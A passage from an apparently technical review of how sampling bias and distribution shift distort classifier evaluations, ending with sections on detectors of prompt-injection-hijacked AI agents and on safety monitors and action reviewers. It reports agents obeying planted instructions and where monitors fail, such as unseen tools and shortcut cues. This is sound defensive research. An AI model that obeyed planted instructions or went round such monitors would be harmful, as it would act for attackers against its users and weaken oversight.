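Even a small labelling error rate matters a great deal when positives are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a violation with a true prevalence of 0.1 per cent. If labellers wrongly label 0.1 per cent of harmless items as violations, about half of the violations they report are mistakes. Weighting increases the effect on recall estimates. In the example with a million posts, the same error rate would add about eight false positives to the nine real ones in the bottom band, where each post has a weight of 100. The estimated recall would drop from 50 to 44 per cent even though the classifier had not changed.

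If the labellers' own true-positive rate $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true prevalence $\theta$ from the measured one, $\theta_L$:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $r$ and $f$, and measuring a false-positive rate near 0.1 per cent takes thousands of carefully checked negatives. Checking every reported positive a second time takes less work, since there are few of them. In the 2026 study, the first author reviewed every tweet that at least one labeller had called hateful.

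That check doesn't find hateful tweets that all three labellers overlooked. One of the study's analyses covers 423 hateful tweets, of which 169 were flagged by only one labeller, 151 by two and 103 by all three. If labellers overlook tweets independently of one another, these counts imply that each finds about 56 per cent of the hateful tweets and all three miss about 8 per cent. The share that all three miss is probably higher, because a tweet that is hard for one labeller tends to be hard for the others. If those tweets are also hard for the classifier, its measured recall is too high.

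### One day, one customer

A random sample from one day represents only that day. News changes who gets attacked and how often, and HateDay and its 2026 extension both use the same 24 hours, so they can't show how much the scores would vary from week to week. A developer with access to the stream can avoid this problem by spreading the same number of labels over several months. Prevalence also depends on how the class is defined. The two studies found 0.7 and 0.29 per cent of tweets hateful on the same day, so a comparison with a benchmark is fair only if both use the same definition.

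On a large platform, a random sample at least avoids the problem of a few prolific authors. The 240,000 random tweets across the eight languages in the 2026 study came from about 215,000 different users. Live traffic in a small or new system can be much more concentrated. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that make payments without a person approving each one. The real payments available for it came from six agents, and one agent made 81.6 per cent of them. The formula for the effective number of users gives at most 1.5 agents. Testing a detector on a random sample of those payments would mostly measure how well it handles one customer's purchases.

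They therefore generated test sessions, taking typical prices from a catalogue of 1,647 services and setting each simulated agent's spending limit relative to its own habits. This avoids copying one customer, but the fraud is simulated too, so the detection rates don't show how often real fraud would get through. Each of the 20 kinds of fraud has about 30 sessions, so its detection rate is uncertain by about 19 points either way. Reducing that to 10 points would take at least 97 sessions of each kind and a pool of 12,000 sessions.

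A developer who has no simulator and gets most traffic from a few customers can draw the same number of cases from each customer and report their scores separately. Equal sampling shifts the average from performance on a random payment towards performance for a random customer. With only six customers, the results are still weak evidence of how the classifier will perform for a seventh.

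## Correcting a narrow-sample figure without new labels

Some developers can't pay for a labelled random sample, or need an accuracy figure before they can get that sample. But they usually have the labelled narrow sample and many unlabelled cases from the target population.

Unlabelled cases alone are not enough to correct an accuracy figure. If a classifier flags 17 per cent of a stream, the flags could all be right or all be wrong, and the stream would look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call such a correction impossible without an assumption about what the curated sample and the general data have in common. There are two usual assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs, but any given input is as likely to be positive in one set as in the other. Under label shift, the prevalence differs,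 but the positives are similar in both sets, as are the negatives.

Lipton and colleagues connect the choice between label shift and covariate shift to the direction of cause. Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as pneumonia causes coughing. In an epidemic, a larger share of the people who cough have pneumonia, which violates the covariate shift assumption, but pneumonia may still cause the same symptoms, as label shift assumes. Covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the label.

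### Weighting the test cases

If only the mix of inputs differs, a developer can count each test case more or less heavily according to how common its kind is in the target population. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed this for training a model, and the same weights work for a test score. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the narrow sample, $q(x)$ its frequency in the target population, and $c_i$ equal 1 if the classifier is right on case $i$ and 0 if not. Then

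$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,c_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The $p(x)$ in the weight cancels the frequency of $x$ in the sample, leaving an average over $q(x)$. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies the formula to the accuracy of sound classifiers when only part of the evaluation data has labels.

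Take an invented classifier of political leaning, tested on 1,000 users.

| Users | Number in sample | Share of sample | Share of target | Weight per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party activists | 600 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.95 |
| Occasional political posters | 300 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary users | 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.65 |

Unweighted accuracy is 0.875 and weighted accuracy is 0.703. This is the reweighting by subgroup from the first section, written case by case.

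The corrected figure rests mostly on 100 people. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the effective sample size to decide whether a weighted estimate is fit to report. The formula is the same as for the effective number of users, with weights in place of shares of posts. Here the effective sample size is 196, and the 95 per cent interval widens from 2 points either way to about 6.6. A developer who labelled 200 random users from the target population would get about the same precision without assuming anything about them.

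Free text has no ready-made groups to count. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a common substitute, training a second model to tell narrow-sample cases from target cases. If the model trains on equal numbers of each and gives a case a probability $s$ of coming from the target, the case's weight is $s/(1-s)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9 and 0.99 gives 99. Narrow samples are often very easy to recognise, as the bot datasets were, and the weights then become extreme.

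Many methods cap the weights to keep them stable, which can raise the effective sample size while making the answer worse. In one simulation in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026), the average error was 0.163 without weights, 0.065 with the exact weights and 0.046 with capped, estimated ones. In another setting, the capped weights had the larger effective sample size but also the larger error (0.126 against 0.101), because the cap ruled out the large weights that the correction needed. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a similar pattern when applying medical trial results to other patients. As the two populations moved apart, the effective sample size of the better weights fell from 828 to 134. A simpler method's fell only from 899 to 644, but its bias was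 four to seven times larger. A large effective sample size is therefore weak evidence that a figure is right, though a small one is still a good reason to distrust it.

### When the sample has no ordinary users

If the example had no ordinary users, their weight would be 0.70 divided by zero. Software that skips the missing group will rescale the other two groups' shares to one sixth and five sixths and report an accuracy of 0.825. The effective sample size rises to 424, so the figure seems better supported, although it leaves out 70 per cent of the target population. Accuracy on the whole population could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.95, depending on how accurate the classifier is on ordinary users. A test on politicians alone has the same gap, however many politicians it includes.

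Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, describe a serious case of this bias in drug development. Chemists have long discarded compounds that looked toxic without testing them, so the models that predict safety were trained on the compounds that remained. Generative AI now proposes compounds like the discarded ones. A model's measured accuracy can stay the same even when there is no longer evidence for relying on it, and reweighting can't fix this because nobody collected results for the discarded compounds.

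A statistical correction requires three conditions. The developer must have measured the variables that influenced selection, selection must not depend on the outcome once those variables are taken into account, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. Narrow samples often break both the second and third conditions. A developer who drops the posts on which labellers disagreed has selected on the labels, and an unlabelled target post doesn't show whether labellers would have agreed on it.

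Weighting by three coarse groups also assumes that the 100 ordinary users in the sample are as easy to classify as ordinary users elsewhere, but they may have been included because a labeller could guess their party. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns, for the related task of estimating prevalence, that the covariate shift assumption may hold when cases are described in full but fail when the description is simplified. When the sample differs too much from the target population, *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking such estimates, recommends collecting targeted labels or narrowing the population that the claim covers. Narrowing the claim needs no new labels, and developers could do it more often.

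### Estimating prevalence from the classifier's own flags

Under label shift, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, so precision at a new prevalence follows from Bayes' rule. The missing number is the prevalence, and the share of target cases that the classifier flags provides it. That share, the apparent prevalence, is made up of correct and false flags:

$$\text{flagged share} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

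Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula from the last section, with the classifier in place of the labellers. The classifier from the first section has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If it flags 13.5 per cent of a stream, the estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or 5 per cent. Its precision on the stream is then (0.8 × 0.05) / 0.135, or 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent on the test set.

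When positives are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate greatly. If the true prevalence is 1 per cent and the false-positive rate on the stream is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the formula gives 2.4 per cent. If the rate is 0.09, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

Huang and colleagues' counts for a detector of market-moving announcements allow a test on real data. On first Fridays, the detector's true-positive rate was 0.677 and its false-positive rate was 0.306. It accepted 38.0 per cent of the consumer-price dates, so the corrected prevalence is (0.380 − 0.306) / (0.677 − 0.306), or 20 per cent. The official calendar gives 10.5 per cent. The corrected estimate is much closer to this than the uncorrected 38 per cent, but it implies a precision of 0.36, when the true figure was 0.18. The plausible range for the first-Friday false-positive rate would allow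 any prevalence from zero to 40 per cent.

Lipton and colleagues extend the correction to any number of classes. They take the table of predicted against true classes from the labelled data, with each cell as a share of all cases, and look for the factor by which each class has grown or shrunk. With two classes and the figures above, the equations are

$$0.08\,w_1 + 0.09\,w_0 = 0.135, \qquad 0.02\,w_1 + 0.81\,w_0 = 0.865$$

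where $w_1$ is the factor for abusive posts and $w_0$ the factor for harmless ones. The solution is $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_0 = 1.056$, so abusive posts fall from 10 to 5 per cent. The method works with a poor or badly calibrated classifier, as long as every class in the target also occurs in the labelled data and the classifier's outputs differ between classes. If its true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, the equations have no unique solution. If they are merely close, small errors in the flagged share become large errors in the prevalence.

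Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had solved the problem with the scores themselves instead of a count of flags. Their method needs calibrated scores, meaning that among training-type cases scored 0.9, nine in ten really are positive. It alternates between two steps:

1. Take a guess $\pi'$ at the target prevalence, starting with the training prevalence $\pi$, and change each score $s$ to what it would be at that prevalence:

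$$s' = \frac{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,s}{\frac{\pi'}{\pi}\,s + \frac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}\,(1-s)}$$

2. Average the new scores over all target cases, use the average as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose half the training cases were positive, and the classifier gives 14 per cent of target cases a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The successive estimates of the share of positives in the target data are 0.5, 0.212, 0.124, 0.092 and 0.076, and they eventually settle at 0.05. Counting the cases flagged as positive and correcting for errors gives the same answer, (0.14 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.05. When the classifier gives more than two distinct scores, the two methods use different information, so their estimates can differ.

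### One share of flags, two answers

Both corrections produce a number whether or not their assumption holds. Suppose the classifier from the first section, which flagged 17 per cent of the test posts, flags 30 per cent of the target. The unlabelled posts then fit two explanations. Under label shift, the prevalence has risen to 29 per cent and precision to 76 per cent. The other possibility is that flagged and unflagged posts are each as likely to be abusive as before, but the stream contains more posts of the kind that the classifier flags. In that case precision is still 47 per cent and the prevalence is about 16 per cent.

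Often neither account is right for narrow samples. Label shift fails because the cases within each class change, as when one author wrote nearly all the racist tweets in training. The correction can then be far off. Wiegand and colleagues' hate-speech classifier treated football as a sign of hate speech and flagged 70 per cent of random sports tweets. True-positive and false-positive rates of 0.75 and 0.13 would roughly match its cross-validated score, and would give a corrected prevalence of (0.70 − 0.13) / 0.62, or 92 per cent, when the true figure was at most 5 per cent.

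The covariate shift assumption fails when the relationship between a feature and the label changes, as it did for the word "earthquake" between cresci-2017 and Twitter at large. The relationship can even reverse, as it did for account activity between some of the bot datasets. Weighting by activity cannot correct for a reversal, because the accuracy within each level of activity has changed.

A developer can catch some violations of the label-shift assumption without new labels by repeating the correction at another threshold or with a different classifier. If the assumption holds, the estimates should agree apart from sampling error. At its higher threshold, the classifier above has a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.011. If it flagged 6 per cent of the stream there, the corrected prevalence would be 10 per cent, against 5 per cent at the lower threshold, and the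 developer should doubt both estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two classifiers trained on the same narrow sample may rely on the same shortcut.

### Estimated accuracy against true accuracy

Moreo compared several label-free estimates of accuracy with true accuracy. For covariate shift, he trained three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using one of three training sets: IMDb users' film reviews, critics' short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, or Yelp reviews of businesses. He then built 100 test sets of 250 reviews each, gradually shifting the mix from the training source to one of the others. For label shift, he took ten tabular datasets and varied the share of positives in the test sets from 0 to 100 per cent.

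The baseline assumes that accuracy on the target data equals accuracy on held-out data from the training source. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases above it equals the held-out accuracy. Its estimate is the share of target cases above the same threshold. Difference of Confidence (DoC) uses many held-out samples to learn how accuracy changes with average confidence. LEAP assumes label shift and estimates the full confusion matrix (predicted against true classes), from which any score can be calculated. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points, calculated from Moreo's results.

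| Test | Baseline | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, trained on IMDb or Rotten Tomatoes | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Covariate shift, trained on Yelp | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Label shift, logistic regression | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The Yelp row is the closest to a narrow sample, because that dataset leaves out three-star reviews and keeps only clear opinions. It also seems to have been the easiest of the three to classify. Accuracy on Yelp was the worst predictor of accuracy elsewhere, and the confidence-based methods removed up to about half of the prediction error. They hardly helped on the other two sources. These averages overstate how well the methods handle shift, because they include test sets with little or no shift. Moreo found that none of the methods compensated for strong covariate shift.

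The label-shift results are better partly because Moreo drew the test sets so that the assumption held exactly. Even then, LEAP was off by 32.5 points for one simple classifier on one dataset, compared with 27.3 for the baseline. In his tests of prevalence estimates, the best methods under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other, so a developer has to know which kind is present. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

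Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when a classifier relies on a shortcut. A classifier that has learned to treat a football hashtag as abuse will assign high confidence to that label on every harmless post containing the hashtag, and ATC would count those predictions as correct. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model under test, and adds a second, more general model. *ODD* (2025) instead looks for where the two sets of data overlap, and reports that without a correction term its estimates often exceed the true accuracy.

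### Whether a better benchmark score means a better classifier

A developer who only has to choose between classifiers needs just their ranking, which may stay the same when a shift in the data changes every score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each model's accuracy on data from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on unfamiliar data. When both axes were rescaled to stretch the ends, the points often fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.5 per cent of the variation for 1,060 models trained on a set of small photographs and tested on a re-collected version of it, and 98.4 per cent for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

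Accuracy was usually lower on unfamiliar data, though, and the size of the drop depended on the pair of datasets. A developer with no labels from the target population can't locate the line relating the two accuracies, and so can't use it to convert a benchmark score into a target score. The ranking of models can also change when they come from different families. On photographs from wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

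The trend did not hold on Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in breast tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on those from the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined Camelyon17 more closely by retraining the last layer of ten trained networks many times, for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. They found inverse patterns, to differing degrees, on four of five other datasets. The pattern vanished when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, which may explain why earlier studies had missed it.

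Their explanation fits narrow samples well. Suppose two classes of object usually appear against different backgrounds in the familiar data, and those backgrounds are swapped in the unfamiliar data. The more a model relies on the background, the higher its familiar score and the lower its unfamiliar one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation between the two scores negative, and that shortcuts make this more likely.

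The ranking is therefore most trustworthy when the two sets of data differ only mildly, the candidates are of the same kind, and a one-question rule can't match their scores. If the sample has a strong shortcut, the top-scoring classifier may be the one that exploits it best. The order can change in practice, as it did when the Spanish and Indonesian hate-speech detectors swapped places on random tweets.

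## Detectors of hijacked AI agents, tested with several checks at once

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as ones that search an inbox or send a payment, and reading what they return. An attacker can hijack the agent by planting instructions in the returned text, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user.

Some classifiers read the record of a session's tool calls and flag hijacked sessions. Their test data can have several of the faults described so far at once. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) checked one set of detectors for most of these faults in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*.

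Abbasi and colleagues began by auditing eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Six evaluations had no test on a second benchmark or source. The other five had only a partial one, for example with attacks from elsewhere but no harmless sessions. They found these evaluations through targeted searches and may have missed others, so the counts may not hold for the whole field.

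### The data and the detectors

Their first source of data was the benchmark that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe in *AgentDrift*. It contains 12,536 invented sessions about email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, all written by one language model:

- **Attacked sessions (5,536):** the agent obeys the planted instructions at least once.
- **Ordinary harmless sessions (4,000).**
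- **Hard negatives (1,500):** harmless sessions that look suspicious, for example because a colleague asks the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address.
- **Failed attacks (1,500):** the agent reads the planted instructions and refuses.

The second source was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real language models work in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions, produced by five commercial models.

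Several detectors were trained on AgentDrift, and each one's threshold was set to flag 80 per cent of the attacked training sessions. The thresholds were not adjusted on test data. The table shows results for four detectors on AgentDrift's own test set of 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. The last column applies Bayes' rule, assuming that 2 per cent of sessions are attacked.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
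|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | ten counts and lengths, such as the number of calls, but no tool names | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined | the same, plus how often the session used each tool | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | the order of the tools, plus the ten counts and lengths | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Text | every word in the record | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | at least 0.77 |

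### Rare attacks and harder harmless sessions

In 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, the combined detector would flag about 15 hijacked sessions and 188 harmless ones, or 12 false alerts for every true one. On the test set, where half the sessions are attacks, its precision at the same threshold is 0.80. At the attack shares in the eleven audited evaluations, its precision would range from 0.43 to 0.96.

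Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The combined detector flags 11.8 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7 per cent of hard negatives. If a share $h$ of the harmless sessions are hard, its false-positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = (1-h)\times 0.118 + h \times 0.387$$

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
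| 27% hard, as in the test set | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold even when the attack rate is fixed at 2 per cent, so a security team that wants to predict its own alerts needs to know both what share of sessions are hijacked and what share of harmless ones look suspicious. Nobody has measured either share for real agents, and Abbasi and colleagues chose 2 per cent only as a plausible figure. If the attack rate were 0.1 per cent, the combined detector's precision would be 0.004.

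### Tools that the detector has not seen

Companies keep giving their agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the harmless training sessions. To lower coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test sessions.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all tools known | False-positive rate, no tools known |
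|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The sequence detector is the best of the three at full coverage but the worst when no tools are known, and the order changes at a coverage of about one half. At 48 per cent, the combined detector scored 0.825, no better than the behaviour detector, which ignores tool names. Choosing the detector with the highest benchmark score would therefore have been a mistake for a company with mostly new tools.

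The reversal comes mainly from inputs that never occurred in training. The sequence detector has a marker for unknown tools, but every tool in the training data was known, so it never learned how to use the marker. The combined detector counts calls to each known tool, and in a session with only new tools all the counts are zero. This multiplies its estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, for harmless and hijacked sessions alike, which raises its false-positive rate. Its ranking also gets worse because it learned the weights for the behaviour features in combination with the tool counts.

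Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the sequence detector by replacing one tool name in five with the unknown-tool marker during training. This raised its AUROC with no known tools from 0.674 to 0.794 and kept its false-positive rate between 0.05 and 0.07 at every level of coverage. It did not reduce performance when all tools were known.

A detector's threshold can fail on new data even when the detector still ranks most hijacked sessions above normal ones. One detector used a general-purpose language model to convert each step's text into numbers, so it could still process new tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one of the five domains with all its tools, the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.001 on familiar domains to 0.106 on held-out web sessions, and its true-positive rate dropped to 0.345 on held-out banking sessions.

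### When a split by task matters

Splitting AgentDrift by task made no clear difference to any score, but Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a large effect on the RAS-Eval benchmark. A detector that read only tool names, response lengths and a code for each call's arguments had an AUROC of 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and test sets. The AUROC of a detector that read the content of the calls dropped from 0.992 to 0.891.

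Tasks in RAS-Eval use different sets of tools, so under a random split a detector can learn which tools go with which task. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a domain share one set of about 20 tools, so a split by task leaves every tool in the training data. A grouped split can therefore expose a problem only if the groups differ in the features the detector uses.

Zavrak's stricter scores may still be too high. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval come from attacks on one language model, while the harmless sessions come from eight. A detector can learn to recognise patterns in that one model's behaviour, and splitting the data by task leaves those patterns in both the training and test data.

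### From one benchmark to the other

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo. They also trained and tested the same kinds of detector within AgentDojo, to check whether they could learn it at all, with no user task appearing in both the training and test sets.

| Detector | AUROC, trained within AgentDojo | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
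| Behaviour | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Combined | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Sequence | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Step text as numbers | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Text | 0.996 | 0.520 |

None of the transferred detectors did better than chance. The text detector scored 0.996 within AgentDojo largely because five fixed phrases occur in 99.6 per cent of the hijacked sessions there and in no harmless one. A rule that only looks for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7 per cent of the unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects an attempt whether or not the agent obeyed.

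AgentDrift has a shortcut too, because its generator followed a separate template for each kind of session. The text "2026" appears in 74 per cent of the ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5 per cent of the attacked ones. The text detector reached 0.999 while ignoring the order of the steps, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain were wrong to conclude that nearly half the attacks could be found only by modelling the sequence of actions. They had based that conclusion on a simpler baseline, which found 55.4 per cent of the attacks.

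An early version of GPT-4o also supplied 81.3 per cent of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions, which makes the effective number of models at most 1.5. Abbasi and colleagues reweighted the hijacked sessions to match the mix of models among the harmless ones, and the combined detector still scored 0.486, so this imbalance does not explain the failure to transfer. It may have raised the scores within AgentDojo, because splitting the data by user task leaves sessions from each model in both the training and test sets.

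Those scores also depended on the grouping. When Abbasi and colleagues split the data by the attacker's goal instead of the user's task, the first three detectors scored between 0.645 and 0.719, while the text detector stayed at 0.987.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. Only 7.5 per cent of AgentDojo's tool calls use a tool that appears in AgentDrift's harmless training sessions. Missing tools can't be the whole explanation, though, because the behaviour and text detectors don't need known tools. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a smaller gap, of 8.0 to 16.5 points, between pooled cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out tests for classifiers of malicious prompts. Of its 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a classifier that recognises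 the source can often infer the label.

### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

Meta released AlignmentCheck, a prompt for a general language model. The prompt contains the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model is used to judge whether the newest step pursues something the user never wanted. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B without any training on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930.

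The monitor plausibly transferred because it could not use the shortcuts that the other detectors had learned. It never receives the text that tools return, so it cannot rely on the five phrases. From its general training, it can also interpret a name such as "send_email", even if the tool is new to it. Its AUROC on AgentDrift dropped from 0.856 to 0.765 when Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names.

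Still, its precision on AgentDojo at a 2 per cent attack rate would be 0.096, because its built-in rule raises too many false alarms. The rule flags a session if any single step looks wrong, and it flagged 90.0 per cent of the hijacked sessions and 17.3 per cent of the harmless ones. With 49 harmless sessions for each hijacked one, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1.8 per cent for more than half the alerts to be correct.

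The same prompt run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 3.8 per cent of the harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31.3 per cent of those in AgentDrift. Its precision was 0.32 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. AgentDrift's hard negatives probably account for part of the difference. The AgentDojo scores may also be optimistic, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on that dataset.

### Recommendations and limits

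Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for testing such detectors:

1. Report AUROC together with average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1 to 10 per cent.
2. State the mix of harmless cases behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
3. Report tool coverage for every split, and include a split with many new tools.
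4. Choose thresholds before looking at any test data, and show how well they hold up on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text detector to show how far surface content separates the classes. Also vary any cue that an attacker controls, such as the length of the returned text.
6. Pair each test across benchmarks with a test within the target benchmark, and state how unsuccessful attacks were labelled.
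7. Apply the same tests to ready-made monitors, including their built-in decision rules.

The sixth matters because how unsuccessful attacks are labeled can change even the AUROC. When Abbasi and colleagues added AgentDojo's 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the harmless class, the transferred combined detector's AUROC rose from 0.473 to 0.626, because the detector scored those sessions lower than ordinary ones.

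The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with only 392 harmless AgentDojo sessions and no attacker who adapts to the detector. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, so its held-out-domain test is extreme, and a similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the combined and behaviour detectors. Abbasi and colleagues also planned many of the analyses after seeing related results, though they fixed the monitor's plan in advance. They tested their own detectors and one reconstruction of a published design, so their scores don't apply to the eleven audited systems.

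### Safety classifiers on real traffic

AI companies can test their classifiers on real user traffic, but they mostly use it to measure false alarms, because real attacks are too rare to measure recall.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. One was Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The ordinary harmless prompts in their test were about coding and came partly from user traffic. Security experts chose the hard negatives, harmless questions that resemble attacks. Each classifier caught 91.4 per cent of short attack prompts. The precision figures are calculated from these rates.

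| Classifier | False-positive rate, ordinary prompts | False-positive rate, hard negatives | Precision at 2%, ordinary prompts | Precision at 2%, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Gemini is the better classifier on ordinary prompts and the probe is better on hard negatives, so which one a developer should prefer depends on the mix of harmless prompts. Here, a benchmark made only of hard negatives would greatly understate precision on general traffic. Kramár and colleagues account for this difference when they set the probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as much as one on a hard negative.

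A public sample of ordinary conversations can also overstate false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds of two early systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public dataset of conversations, but those systems refused only 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of production traffic. The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of a month's traffic. Its forerunner, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 per cent on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Some of the refused conversations may have been harmful, so these rates are upper limits on false alarms.

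Anthropic and OpenAI also have language models that review a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a small test on real dangerous actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a larger test with planted commands. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) measured the recall of OpenAI's reviewer only on constructed cases and a benchmark, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

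| Company | Cases | Origin | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 tool calls by employees | real | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 actions that exceeded what the user wanted | real | 83% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 attempts to send data outside | constructed | 94.3% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | constructed | 89% |
| OpenAI | actions that users had approved | real | 0.9% |
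| OpenAI | actions that exceeded what the user wanted | constructed | 90.3% |
| OpenAI | planted instructions, three kinds of harm | constructed | 99.3% |
| OpenAI | planted instructions, all kinds of harm | constructed | 90.2% |

Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of the real dangerous actions and 5.7 per cent of the constructed ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent, but even the low end is above 5.7 per cent. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't come only from the constructed cases being easier. In a later test, the reviewer missed 7 per cent of synthetic attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic.

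OpenAI's recall depends on which cases are counted, falling from 99.3 per cent on planted instructions alone to 90.2 per cent when deletion and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they were not serious enough. The 0.9 per cent false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it counts every action a user approved as safe, but paid testers in Anthropic's test rejected only 13.6 per cent of planted commands.

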